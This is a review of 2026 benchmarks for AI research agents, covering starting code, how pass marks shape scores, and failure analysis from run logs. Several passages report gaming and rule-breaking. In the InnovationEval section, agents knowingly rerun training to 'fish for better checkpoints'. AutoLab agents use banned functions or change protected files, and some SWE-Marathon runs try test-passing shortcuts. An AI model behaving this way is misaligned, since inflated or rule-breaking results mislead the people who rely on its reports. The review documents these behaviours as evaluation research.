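Four of the five backbones had the same score on meta-learning, −4.9. GPT-4o also scored −4.9 in two further experiments, in which it received research ideas from people or from another AI system. Different methods would be unlikely to produce identical scores, so the agents may all have submitted nearly the same program, perhaps one close to the supplied code. If so, their valid submissions show that the starting code worked but are weak evidence of the agents' own ability.

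The meta-learning task also shows why starting with working code could matter so much. A submission must contain a "meta-learner" that returns a "learner", which in turn returns a "predictor". An agent that starts without any code has to get this structure right before it can receive any score. If InnoGym's version of the task has the same structure, that would fit InnoGym's explanation that complex requirements caused the failures.

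### Why the comparison with InnoGym is not clean

The two benchmarks differ in more than their starting code:

| | InnoGym | MLRC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Instructions and a validator, no reference solution | Working baseline and evaluation programs |
| Backbone | DeepSeek-v3.1 | Five older models |
| Scaffold | MLAB, CodeAct and AIDE | MLAB |
| Runs per agent and task | 3 | 8 |
| Time budget on these tasks | 12 hours | 5 hours |

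InnoGym and MLRC-Bench prepared their tasks separately, so competitions with the same name may also differ in edition, data and hardware. MLRC-Bench uses the meta-learning contest from NeurIPS 2022, with five image datasets for training and five for testing. Its action-localisation task comes from the second Perception Test challenge, held in 2024, and has 1,608 training videos, 401 validation videos and 5,359 test videos. The training data include video and audio features, so an agent doesn't have to extract them. Both tasks ran on a V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory.

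MLRC-Bench's agents had less than half the time and used older models, which should have made the benchmark harder, yet they still produced valid submissions. More attempts would make a valid submission more likely, but InnoGym also ran each task nine times across its three scaffolds. The starting code is therefore the most likely explanation, although easier data or a better-prepared software environment could have had the same effect.

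The results were similar for a third competition, next-product recommendation. Only two of InnoGym's nine runs were valid, while all five backbones made valid submissions to the MLRC-Bench version but again barely improved on the baseline.

### ResearchGym: working code is not always enough

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on unfinished research projects. It took the code of five conference papers from 2025, removed the method each paper proposed, and kept the data, the older baseline methods and the grading programs. The agent has to invent a method that beats the strongest baseline. Each project has several sub-tasks, one of which is the main target, and the five projects have 39 sub-tasks in total.

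An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each project three times, with 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. It obtained a valid score on the main sub-task in 12 of 15 runs but completed only 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs.

The result of that run is mixed, though Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as better than the original paper's own method. The task was to explain a model's predictions from time series, and the grader used two measures. On one, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.463 for the paper's method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the paper's method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). The agent is ahead overall only when the two scores are averaged.

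Garikaparthi and colleagues then tested three explanations for the poor results:

Continuing the best run on each project for another 12 hours, with another $10, did not improve the results. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries. In the original runs, performance had usually levelled off after about nine hours.

To test whether the agent failed because it didn't know what to try, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it a short description of the method they had removed. None of the five runs with this hint beat the baseline. On one project, the agent understood the idea and planned to train a model to generate synthetic training data, but the model never produced any. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea is a bigger obstacle than having one.

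The hint may still have helped. The main comparison is between one hinted run per project and the best of three ordinary runs, which favors the ordinary runs. The hinted run scored higher than the average ordinary run on three of the five projects.

MLRC-Bench also found that ideas alone weren't enough. When GPT-4o received ideas from leading human solutions, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5.

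**A poor scaffold**

Two commercial coding agents were also tested, with 24 hours and $20 per run. The table shows each agent's score as a share of the original paper's score, averaged over the five projects, with failures counted as zero.

| Agent | Average score | Sub-tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym's agent, GPT-5 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| The same agent with a hint | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| The same agent with tools for parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
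| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

Codex did best, but it had a different backbone, a different scaffold and twice the budget, so we can't tell which of these helped. The tools for running parallel jobs seem to have hurt. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. The scaffold study also found that parallelism did not help, although it used several agents rather than one agent with several jobs.

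### Which factor each experiment isolates

| Experiment | Factor tested | What limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold study: chat or coding agent | Direct access to files and programs | No figures for the size of the effect |
| Scaffold study: search rules, Malena and teams | How the agent organises its work | Mostly one backbone; teams shared one machine |
| Scaffold study: published scaffolds | The scaffold as a whole | The researchers' own scaffold may have had better settings |
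| Scaffold study: different backbones in Malena | The backbone | The models differ in size, training and many other ways |
| MLE-bench 2024: eight attempts | Number of attempts | Success counts the best attempt, which the agent doesn't have to identify |
| MLE-bench 2024: 100 hours | Time | One weak backbone; the limit on programs also rose |
| ResearchGym: 12 more hours | Time and money together | Only the best run on each project continued |
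| ResearchGym: hint | Knowing which method to try | One run per project |
| InnoGym and MLRC-Bench | Starting code, but not in isolation | Backbone, time, attempts and possibly data also differ |

The scaffold study is the best controlled of these, but its agents all started without a working solution. None of the experiments gave the same agent the same competition both with and without starting code. The most direct test for InnoGym's two failed tasks would be to rerun DeepSeek-v3.1 in MLAB with the same data, hardware and 12-hour limit, but with a working baseline in the folder. If the new runs were valid and scored near the baseline, the original zeros would mostly reflect the difficulty of building a first working program.

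## How the pass mark shapes the results of 2026 benchmarks

Almost all current agents score zero if the pass mark is far above their ability and pass if it is far below. Several 2026 benchmarks publish graded scores alongside or instead of pass rates, which shows how much the choice of pass mark matters.

### Steady progress under two pass marks

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, and the reference solution scores 100 on each. A better solution can score more. Six agents come out half a year apart, and each scores 20 points more than its predecessor on every task. The fourth agent scores 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 on the five tasks.

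| Agent | Average score | Tasks passed with a mark of 95 | Tasks passed with a mark of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 120 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With a pass mark of 95, the first four agents look equally incapable and the fifth seems to be a sudden breakthrough. Progress seems to stop at the third agent if the pass mark is 45, even though the sixth scores twice as high as the third. Only the average score shows that the agents improved at a constant rate.

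### Eight benchmarks scored again

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked for both effects in real results. In November they rescored the published runs of eight agent benchmarks under different rules. The eight include MLE-bench, METR's tasks and ALE-Bench, a set of 40 past programming contests on optimisation problems.

Dong and colleagues test whether a benchmark separates the best agents by sorting its top ten into tiers. They go down the ranking from the leader and start a new tier whenever an agent does significantly worse than the leader of the current tier. If all ten agents end up in one tier, the benchmark doesn't separate any of the other nine from the leader.

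Pass-or-fail scoring records too little about each run to rank agents of similar ability. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in public software projects, agents ranked next to each other typically score 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs, and this share varies by about 2 percentage points between agents, so the order of neighbouring agents is mostly noise.

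The other loss comes from where the pass mark is set. ALE-Bench officially uses the average contest score, which sorts the top ten of its 145 models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues instead set a pass mark at the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but the pass mark did not record by how much. Giving credit for how far runs exceeded the median separated the top ten again, while giving partial credit to runs below it did not.

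The usual remedy is to raise the pass mark. To test this, Dong and colleagues split the ALE-Bench models into two groups, with 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the top ten, earlier models | Earlier models scoring zero on every task | Tiers in the top ten, later models | Later models scoring zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
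| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 89% | 2 | 73% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 0% | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark at the contest winner's score separates the newest models but gives almost all the older ones zero. A mark low enough to separate the older models leaves the newer ones tied. Each pass mark therefore separates models in only one range of ability. However, Dong and colleagues changed only the mark, and a new version of a benchmark usually has new tasks too.

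### The log-ratio score

The graded score in the table compares a run's result *J* with two fixed points: a baseline, *J*₀, and a strong reference result, *J*₁. For a valid run, the score is

*s* = log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. An invalid run scores 0. If the baseline result is 100 points and the reference result is 400, then:

- a run with 200 points scores 0.5, because it has doubled the baseline once and the reference has doubled it twice;
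- a run with 800 points scores 1.5;
- a run with 6,400 points or more scores 3.

The formula also works for running times and other quantities where lower is better, since both logarithms then change sign.

Dong and colleagues chose logarithms so that equal ratios would earn equal credit, whatever the unit of measurement. On a linear scale, the run with 6,400 points would score 21 and could outweigh dozens of other tasks. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. The maximum of 3 limits how much a weak reference can inflate a score. For quantities without a natural zero, which include many Kaggle metrics, Dong and colleagues recommend a linear scale with the same minimum and maximum.

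Graded scoring did not help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, the medal mark separates the top ten agents into four tiers, while the graded score separates them into only three. Some Kaggle metrics produce extreme values, which add noise to the graded score, and the medal mark is still within the range of current agents' abilities. The evidence that pass marks suit only one range of ability also comes mainly from ALE-Bench, and Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of its 95 later models.

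With such a score, many of InnoGym's valid runs would earn partial credit, but the two tasks without a valid submission would still score zero.

### Discarded measurements

Some tests measure a run's quality but don't report the measurement. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. In one, the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, checks that the time is below a limit, and reports only pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks have tests like this.

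They ran 13 of the 18 tasks again with four models, three times each, and recorded the measurements. Three of the models tied when scored by pass or fail. All runs by these three models passed a task on speeding up a financial calculation, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Across the 13 tasks, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference solution. With only three runs per task, these results are better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall.

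### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench: many near misses

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (October 2026) is a clear example of a benchmark with a high pass mark, and it reports both kinds of score for the same runs. Its 46 tasks include repairing a robot's mapping software, reconstructing data from scientific figures and playing long computer games. The tasks come from professional and scientific work rather than old competitions, and some are adapted from earlier agent benchmarks.

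The designers divided each task into subtasks and gave each subtask a score *r* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*. The reward for a run is the weighted average:

*R* = Σ *w r* / Σ *w*.

A run passes if *R* is at least 0.95. Each of 17 models made one run per task with a 90-minute limit, for a total of 782 runs. The paper's counts also allow us to work out the solve rate at other pass marks:

| Pass mark | Runs that reach it | Solve rate, all models |
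|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25 | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% |

Lowering the pass mark from 1.00 to 0.85 would multiply the solve rate by almost five without any change in what the agents did. Lowering it only to 0.95 would reduce the number of models that solve nothing from ten of the 17 to two.

Most failures were partial, with 491 runs (62.8%) scoring between 0.05 and the pass mark and 241 (30.8%) scoring below 0.05. The next table gives both measures for the best model and several others.

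| Backbone | Tasks passed at 0.95 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 of 46 (28.3%) | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 of 46 (2.2%) | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 46 (2.2%) | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 46 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 of 46 | 0.10 |

The median model passed two tasks, slightly more than GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.4. Grok 4.5 passed 13 times as many tasks as GLM 5.2, but its mean reward was only 1.6 times as high. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both have a solve rate of zero, yet Kimi K2.6 earned about the same mean reward as GPT-5.4. Kimi K2.6 scored at least 0.75 on five tasks, and its best run scored 0.94, which is 0.01 below the pass mark.

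The mean reward depends on how the designers chose and weighted the subtasks, so a score of 0.25 doesn't show that an agent did a quarter of the useful work. To limit easy points, the designers gave little weight to checks of file formats and simple examples, and made most of the reward depend on harder cases that the agent can't see.

The low solve rates result partly from how the designers selected tasks. They wrote 120 candidates, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on them repeatedly with a 90-minute limit, and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. Low scores on the 46 that remained are therefore unsurprising, and they don't measure how agents would do on a typical long task.

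The time limit also affects which runs pass. Of the 660 failed runs whose endings the paper classifies, 518 (79%) ran out of time while the agent was still working. Most of these were far from finished, with mean rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. A few more minutes would probably not have been enough for most of them, but the benchmark does measure speed as well as skill. In another 124 runs, the agent ended the run itself before the time limit, and 14 of those had already reached 0.75.

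### The case for a strict mark

*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for coding agents, discards any attempt that reaches the five-hour limit and runs the task again. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* would count the same unfinished run as a failure.

However, *sudo L7* is stricter on quality. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two most important classes, and a partly met criterion counts as missed. The paper calls this rule "strict on purpose".

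A strict pass mark makes sense because a user who wants a working program may have little use for one that does 90% of the job, especially if finding the missing 10% takes as long as writing the program. Partial credit can make an agent that writes incomplete programs look more useful than it is. The strict pass rate shows whether someone can hand over the task and rely on the result, while the graded score is better for measuring progress. A benchmark can report both, and *sudo L7* also calculates a graded reward, although its leaderboard ranks models by pass rate.

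### Why one study gave up medals

Even a Kaggle bronze medal can be too strict a pass mark for small models. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 45 Kaggle competitions and tested them on 14 others. To save computing time, they replaced most program runs during training with a world model, a language model that predicts a program's result.

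One paper does not count medals because the counts barely change for such small models. Medal counts also depend heavily on a few easy contests where near-perfect accuracy is possible and a good program earns gold straight away.

The study therefore scored each model by its percentile on the human leaderboard, averaged over eight attempts. Training raised the smaller model's average from 7.3 to 16.4 and the larger model's from 9.6 to 21.6, both still far below medal level.

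The choice of score affects training as well as reported results. In Yang and colleagues' method, the model makes eight attempts at a task and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the average of the eight. If the score recorded only whether an attempt won a medal, and all eight missed, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that task. With percentiles, the model can still learn from the differences between better and worse failed attempts.

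### What agents achieve on day-long tasks

Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 give agents four to 20 hours per task and use graded scores. Their tasks are not described as past competitions, so the results don't carry over directly to Kaggle or InnoGym.

| Benchmark | Tasks and their source | Time budget | Runs per task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34, from real technical fields | up to 20 hours | 5 | none; scores from 0 to 100% |
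| OWE-Bench | 26, written by engineers and scientists | 4 to 18 hours | 8 | none; scores from 0 to 100% |
| FrontierML | 25 open problems in machine learning | 12 hours | not reported | a "high-performance level", alongside a graded score |

**FrontierSWE v2** dates from September 2026. *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, lists tasks such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, decoding speech from brain recordings, and training a weather-forecasting model. The main result is the mean score over five runs, averaged across all tasks. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five, which shows how reliable an agent is.

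**OWE-Bench** (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, includes tasks such as designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and locating the faults behind a series of earthquakes. The agent starts with a working solution and tries to improve it. The starting solution scores 0%, and 100% is an estimated ceiling on what current technology could achieve.

Cole and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark. A working solution can nearly always be improved, and they wanted to see whether agents could judge for themselves when to stop. They tested 14 models in 2,912 total runs. The table shows five of the models.

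| Backbone | Mean score | Best of eight runs, averaged over tasks | Tasks where at least one run beat the starting solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | 26 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | 26 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | 45.6% | 26 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 23.4% | 25 of 26 |
| Inkling | 1.1% | 3.8% | 20 of 26 |

The last column shows the effect of a low pass mark. If a task counted as solved when any of eight runs improved on the starting solution, six models would solve every task, though their mean scores range from 29.1% to 54.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would solve all but one. If the pass mark were the ceiling, the aircraft task would look nearly impossible, since only one of 112 runs reached the ceiling.

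Six of the ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set, while others are engineering estimates or targets that the task's author chose. So 54.6% is not a percentage of human ability. Cole and colleagues also rejected any task on which a leading agent got two thirds of the way to the ceiling, and they accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that had passed the automated checks.

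Six models ran with time budgets from 1/128 of the normal limit up to the full limit, and all of them did better with more time. Their ranking changed with the budget, with GPT-6 Astra ranking higher when time was short and Claude Fable 5.2 when it was long. Few runs hit the time limit, unlike on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, and 91% ended when the agent submitted its final version.

However, agents scored 18 points lower on hidden test cases than on the cases they could see. They overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, so an agent that stops when it thinks it has passed will often be wrong.

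**FrontierML**, which the start-up Synthetic Sciences presented on November 19, 2026, has results that resemble InnoGym's. Radar Digital's news report *FrontierML* describes open research problems on subjects such as reinforcement learning and training language models without backpropagation, the standard algorithm. Agents have powerful H100 processors but can't see how the final evaluation works, so they must devise their own measures of progress.

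None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 tasks, so the solve rate at that level is zero. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, still had a mean score of 0.523. We can't tell whether the models came close to the high-performance level without knowing where it lies on that scale.

A model can fail a benchmark task by a small margin, as a research task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* shows. The agent has 24 hours to write a program that compresses a dataset as far as possible. An existing compressor, NNCP, needs 1.2435 bits per byte of data. Claude Fable 5.2's program needed 1.2505, Claude Opus 5.5's 1.3120 and GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.3748. If passing required matching NNCP, all three models would fail, although Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of it.

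### MirrorCode: weeks of human work in 14 hours

Epoch AI and METR released MirrorCode in June 2026, a benchmark in which agents have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. They can read the manual, run the original program as often as they like and compare its output with that of their own version. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

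Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports the best-known result, in which Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need two to 17 weeks, but this is a judgment and was not measured by having people do the task.

Under MirrorCode's strict pass mark, Epoch AI explains, a program counts as solved only if its output matches the original's exactly on every test, including the roughly one third of tests that the agent never sees. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but still count as failures, because they missed an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably treats this result as nearly perfect, but the pass rate alone doesn't show how close these versions came.

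Even with this rule, the scores are far from zero. Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, though every model failed on the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

The generous budgets probably helped. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to $1–10 per task. Memorisation may have helped too, since the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to remember.

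### InnovationEval: a new training method

The result was much less impressive in a second Epoch AI evaluation, InnovationEval. An agent has to invent a method of post-training, the further training a language model gets after learning from large amounts of text. The method should improve on a strong baseline by as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) does. SDPO is a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

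*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on two agents, running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The Fable 5 agent made no improvement. The Sol agent's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown.

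If passing requires matching SDPO, both agents score zero. The graded result is more informative here but hardly changes the conclusion. Sol's gain was small and seems to have come from copying older methods it had already learned.

Both agents then repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

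Owen and Bye also tested agents with knowledge of the published method, SDPO. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the three models matched the published result. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments.

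### Is length or novelty the harder part?

The two Epoch AI results suggest that the need for a new method is the bigger obstacle. Agents can finish work that would take a person weeks if they know exactly what the result should be, but they struggle to discover something new even with a large computing budget. The low scores on MLRC-Bench, where runs were much shorter, also suggest this, although Zhang and colleagues tested models that are now old.

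But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because agents also failed when they knew the method. This happened in InnovationEval, and in ResearchGym when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their agent a hint.

Designing experiments may not be the weak point either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming by having each model choose the experiments while the same second agent wrote the code for all of them. On eight new, open-ended research problems, with up to 120 hours for each, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

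The difference in feedback between MirrorCode and InnovationEval may explain more than the length or novelty of their tasks. In MirrorCode, the agent can check its output against the original program at any time, and each mismatch points to a specific mistake. It can also rebuild a toolkit one command at a time, so a project of several weeks may be a series of short jobs. In InnovationEval, every test of an idea requires an expensive training run, and the result is noisy enough that a useless method can look good by chance.

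Length still matters when the feedback is good, since no model succeeded on MirrorCode's most complex programs. InnovationEval has only one problem, and its target is one human method, so it can't show how well agents would do research in general. To separate the causes, researchers would need tasks of equal length and equally clear feedback, only some of which require a new method.

In competitions, the pass mark partly determines how much novelty a task requires. An agent can win many Kaggle medals by applying known methods well, but setting a new record, InnoGym's top mark, may require a new idea. Raising the pass mark from a medal to a record can therefore turn a test of engineering into a test of invention, even with the same data and scoring formula.

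## Why runs fail, as read from their logs

Researchers read a run's logs to learn why it fell short, because neither a pass rate nor a graded score shows the reason. The logs record every message, command, program and error.

### How researchers label a failure

Five studies from 2026 analyzed logs using one or more of three methods: reading them directly, having a language model read and label them, and automatically counting events such as repeated errors. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) and *TraceML* (2026) studied Kaggle competitions. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) used GTOC 12, a contest on spacecraft trajectories. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on new tasks.

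| Study | Date | Tasks | Backbone | Material | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| del Campo and colleagues | Feb 2026 | GTOC 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | over 600 debugging steps | people |
| Xu and colleagues | June 2026 | 36 optimisation tasks | 11 models | 302 runs that scored zero | people |
| Desai and colleagues | June 2026 | 10 of 20 software projects | several models | 526 failed runs | GPT-5.5 |
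| *TraceML* | Aug 2026 | 7 Kaggle competitions | GPT-5.4-mini | 13 agent runs and 430 human notebook histories | small models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's labels |
| Au and colleagues | Aug 2026 | 9 Kaggle competitions | GPT-5-mini | 8,162 programs from AIDE runs | counts of errors |

Labels can be wrong. A human check of 100 of *TraceML*'s labels for the purpose of an edit found that 81 were correct. Desai and colleagues used only GPT-5.5 and did not measure whether another model would agree.

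A label can correctly describe how a run failed without explaining why. For example, an agent that submits after 20 minutes of a two-hour budget may have run out of ideas, wrongly believed it had finished, been encouraged to submit by the scaffold, or not been told how much time it had. The label "gave up early" fits all four cases, but each needs a different remedy.

A failed run can also fit several labels, so each label's share of failures depends on how researchers choose among them. GPT-5.5 flagged weak testing in 524 of the 526 failed runs on SWE-Marathon. Desai and colleagues used a fixed order of priority to give each run one main label, which was weak testing in only 21 runs (4%). They labelled only failures, and weak testing would explain little about them if most successful runs had it too.

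A better test of a cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. Au and colleagues and *TraceML* both did this.

### Five kinds of failure

The failures in these studies fall into five kinds, some of which leave the agent with nothing to submit and others with a poor result.

| Kind of failure | Usual result | Evidence from competition tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and data handling | No submission if no program works; otherwise a poor one | Yes, from Kaggle and GTOC 12 |
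| Invalid output | No valid submission | Yes, but mainly from GTOC 12 |
| Poor use of time | A poor submission if the agent stops early; none if time runs out first | Some; most comes from other tasks |
| Weak validation | A poor submission, or one worse than the agent's best | Some; the largest count comes from software projects |
| Lack of a good method | A poor submission | Yes, from Kaggle and GTOC 12 |

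A poor solution in the right form would have been valid on InnoGym's two tasks, so weak validation and the lack of a good method are unlikely to explain the missing submissions.

### Environment and data handling

Au and colleagues ran AIDE, with GPT-5-mini as its underlying model, on nine Kaggle tasks with tabular (spreadsheet-style) data. They ran each task ten times, for two hours on 22 processor cores, and 17 of the 90 runs ended without a valid submission.

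AIDE wasted much of this time repeating earlier bugs. When a program crashes, the backbone receives the error message only while repairing that program. When it drafts or improves a different program, it doesn't have the message and often makes the same mistake. In one run on a rainfall task, the backbone kept using a setting that the installed version of LightGBM, a popular prediction library, no longer accepted. Of the 74 programs in that run, 72 failed.

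The researchers added a shared list of what had crashed and what had worked, and included it in every later prompt. They also made the scaffold abandon a line of work after a timeout or an empty log.

| Measure | Ordinary AIDE | With the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that hit an already known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Bugs fixed at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
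| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Runs in the top 10% of the human leaderboard | 22 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

On the rainfall task, the matching run with the list produced 31 working programs out of 39. The final score rose from 0.875 to 0.952, where guessing gives 0.5. The list also raised the number of top-10% results from 18 to 29 for ML-Master, another scaffold, although all 90 of its ordinary runs had already made valid submissions. Repeated bugs can therefore lower quality even when they don't prevent a submission.

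The shared memory may not explain all of the improvement. A list that starts empty can't help with a run's first program, but the first program worked in 69% of runs with the list, compared with 3% of ordinary runs. Some of the advice therefore seems to have been in place from the start. The result still shows that an agent gains a lot from knowing the quirks of its software, however it learns them.

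These figures come from one small backbone model. A stronger model might write code that fits the current version of the library, and a coding agent that works in one long session, such as Malena, still has its earlier error messages in context. Repeated bugs could explain some of AIDE's missing submissions on InnoGym, but they are less likely to explain those of MLAB and CodeAct, which work through a task step by step instead of starting many separate programs.

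Data-handling errors can be harder to notice than a crash. Del Campo and colleagues found many such errors in the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC), which the European Space Agency started in 2005. Teams of engineers and mathematicians have about four weeks to solve a spaceflight problem. GTOC 12, held in 2023, asked them to plan a fleet of ships that would place mining equipment on asteroids, return later for the material and bring it to Earth between 2035 and 2050. Teams could choose from 60,000 asteroids, and the score depended on the mass they brought back.

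The researchers adapted AIDE to this task and gave it the contest's official validator. No attempt passed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 first drafts. The researchers gave 50 of them up to five repairs each and found mostly simple errors, such as bad indentation and calls to library functions that don't exist. They then selected the 20 best drafts and allowed up to 20 repairs each. At this stage, the most serious and widespread problem was inconsistent units and coordinates. The programs mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, often because a library used different units from the task description.

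The agent also misdiagnosed errors. In one example, a routine that finds an orbit between two points failed because it received distances in astronomical units instead of kilometres. The agent responded by searching a wider range of launch dates, which could not fix the problem. It rarely printed the values of its variables to find the cause of an error.

### Invalid output

Some of the GTOC 12 failures came from formatting and debugging rather than physics. The agent kept adding an empty line to the end of its solution file, which crashed the validator, and often failed to remove it even after repeated error messages. Its repairs also tended to change several unrelated things at once and create new bugs. Del Campo and colleagues added warnings about empty lines and units to the prompt and report that they were very useful, although no attempt became valid.

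A valid submission in GTOC 12 needs more than the correct file format. A ship must arrive within 1,000 kilometres of its asteroid and match the asteroid's speed to within one metre per second. Even the simplest mission, in which one ship visits one asteroid, waits and returns, requires a correct simulation of the flight. On a Kaggle task, by contrast, a correctly formatted file of guesses is valid. Failure to produce a valid submission is therefore weaker evidence of trouble with file formats in GTOC 12 than on InnoGym.

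An agent can also produce working output that breaks the rules. Xu and colleagues found a modest number of such runs in AutoLab, half of them on a single task. In these runs, agents used a banned function, changed a protected file or left extra files behind.

In SWE-Marathon, 13.8% of runs included at least one attempt to pass the tests by a shortcut instead of doing the work. None of these attempts earned a reward, according to Desai and colleagues, so the score alone would not distinguish such a run from one that failed without trying a shortcut.

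### Poor use of time

AutoLab provides the clearest examples of agents that stop too early or too late. Engineers and researchers based its 36 tasks on problems from their own work, such as speeding up a sorting program or training a small model. The agent starts with correct but slow or otherwise weak code and has two to 12 hours to improve it. Xu and colleagues tested 17 models with three runs per task, then read all 302 zero-score runs by 11 of them, about a quarter of those 11 models' 1,188 runs.

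GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus often used the whole budget without submitting anything. On GPU programming tasks, nine of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12 runs took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. Open-weight models sometimes spent most of a two-hour budget reasoning about a single step. In the scaffold study, long reasoning also left MLEvolve with time for only a few programs.

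One AutoLab task shows what an agent can gain by continuing to revise its work. The agent had to speed up a calculation that took about 750 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 measured and revised its program 44 times in roughly 40 minutes and reduced the time to 18 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the human reference solution. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script only once before it stopped.

Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt does. But an agent that keeps finding improvements has a good reason to continue, so persistence may partly result from success. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came second overall with a median of only 12 steps per run, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6.

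Early stopping is hard to interpret because it can depend on the scaffold. The researchers ran four models on 25 of the tasks in three scaffolds, one of which had a prompt telling the agent not to submit its first working version. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 in that scaffold and 0.21 in a simpler one. A user who saw only the lower score might blame the model for a problem that the scaffold could fix.

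GPT-5.4's average, by contrast, fell by 0.03 when the standard scaffold was replaced with the one that encouraged persistence. Either the prompt did not make the model work for longer, or the extra work did not help. The model may have stopped early because it had no better approach to try, in which case a longer run would not have fixed the problem.

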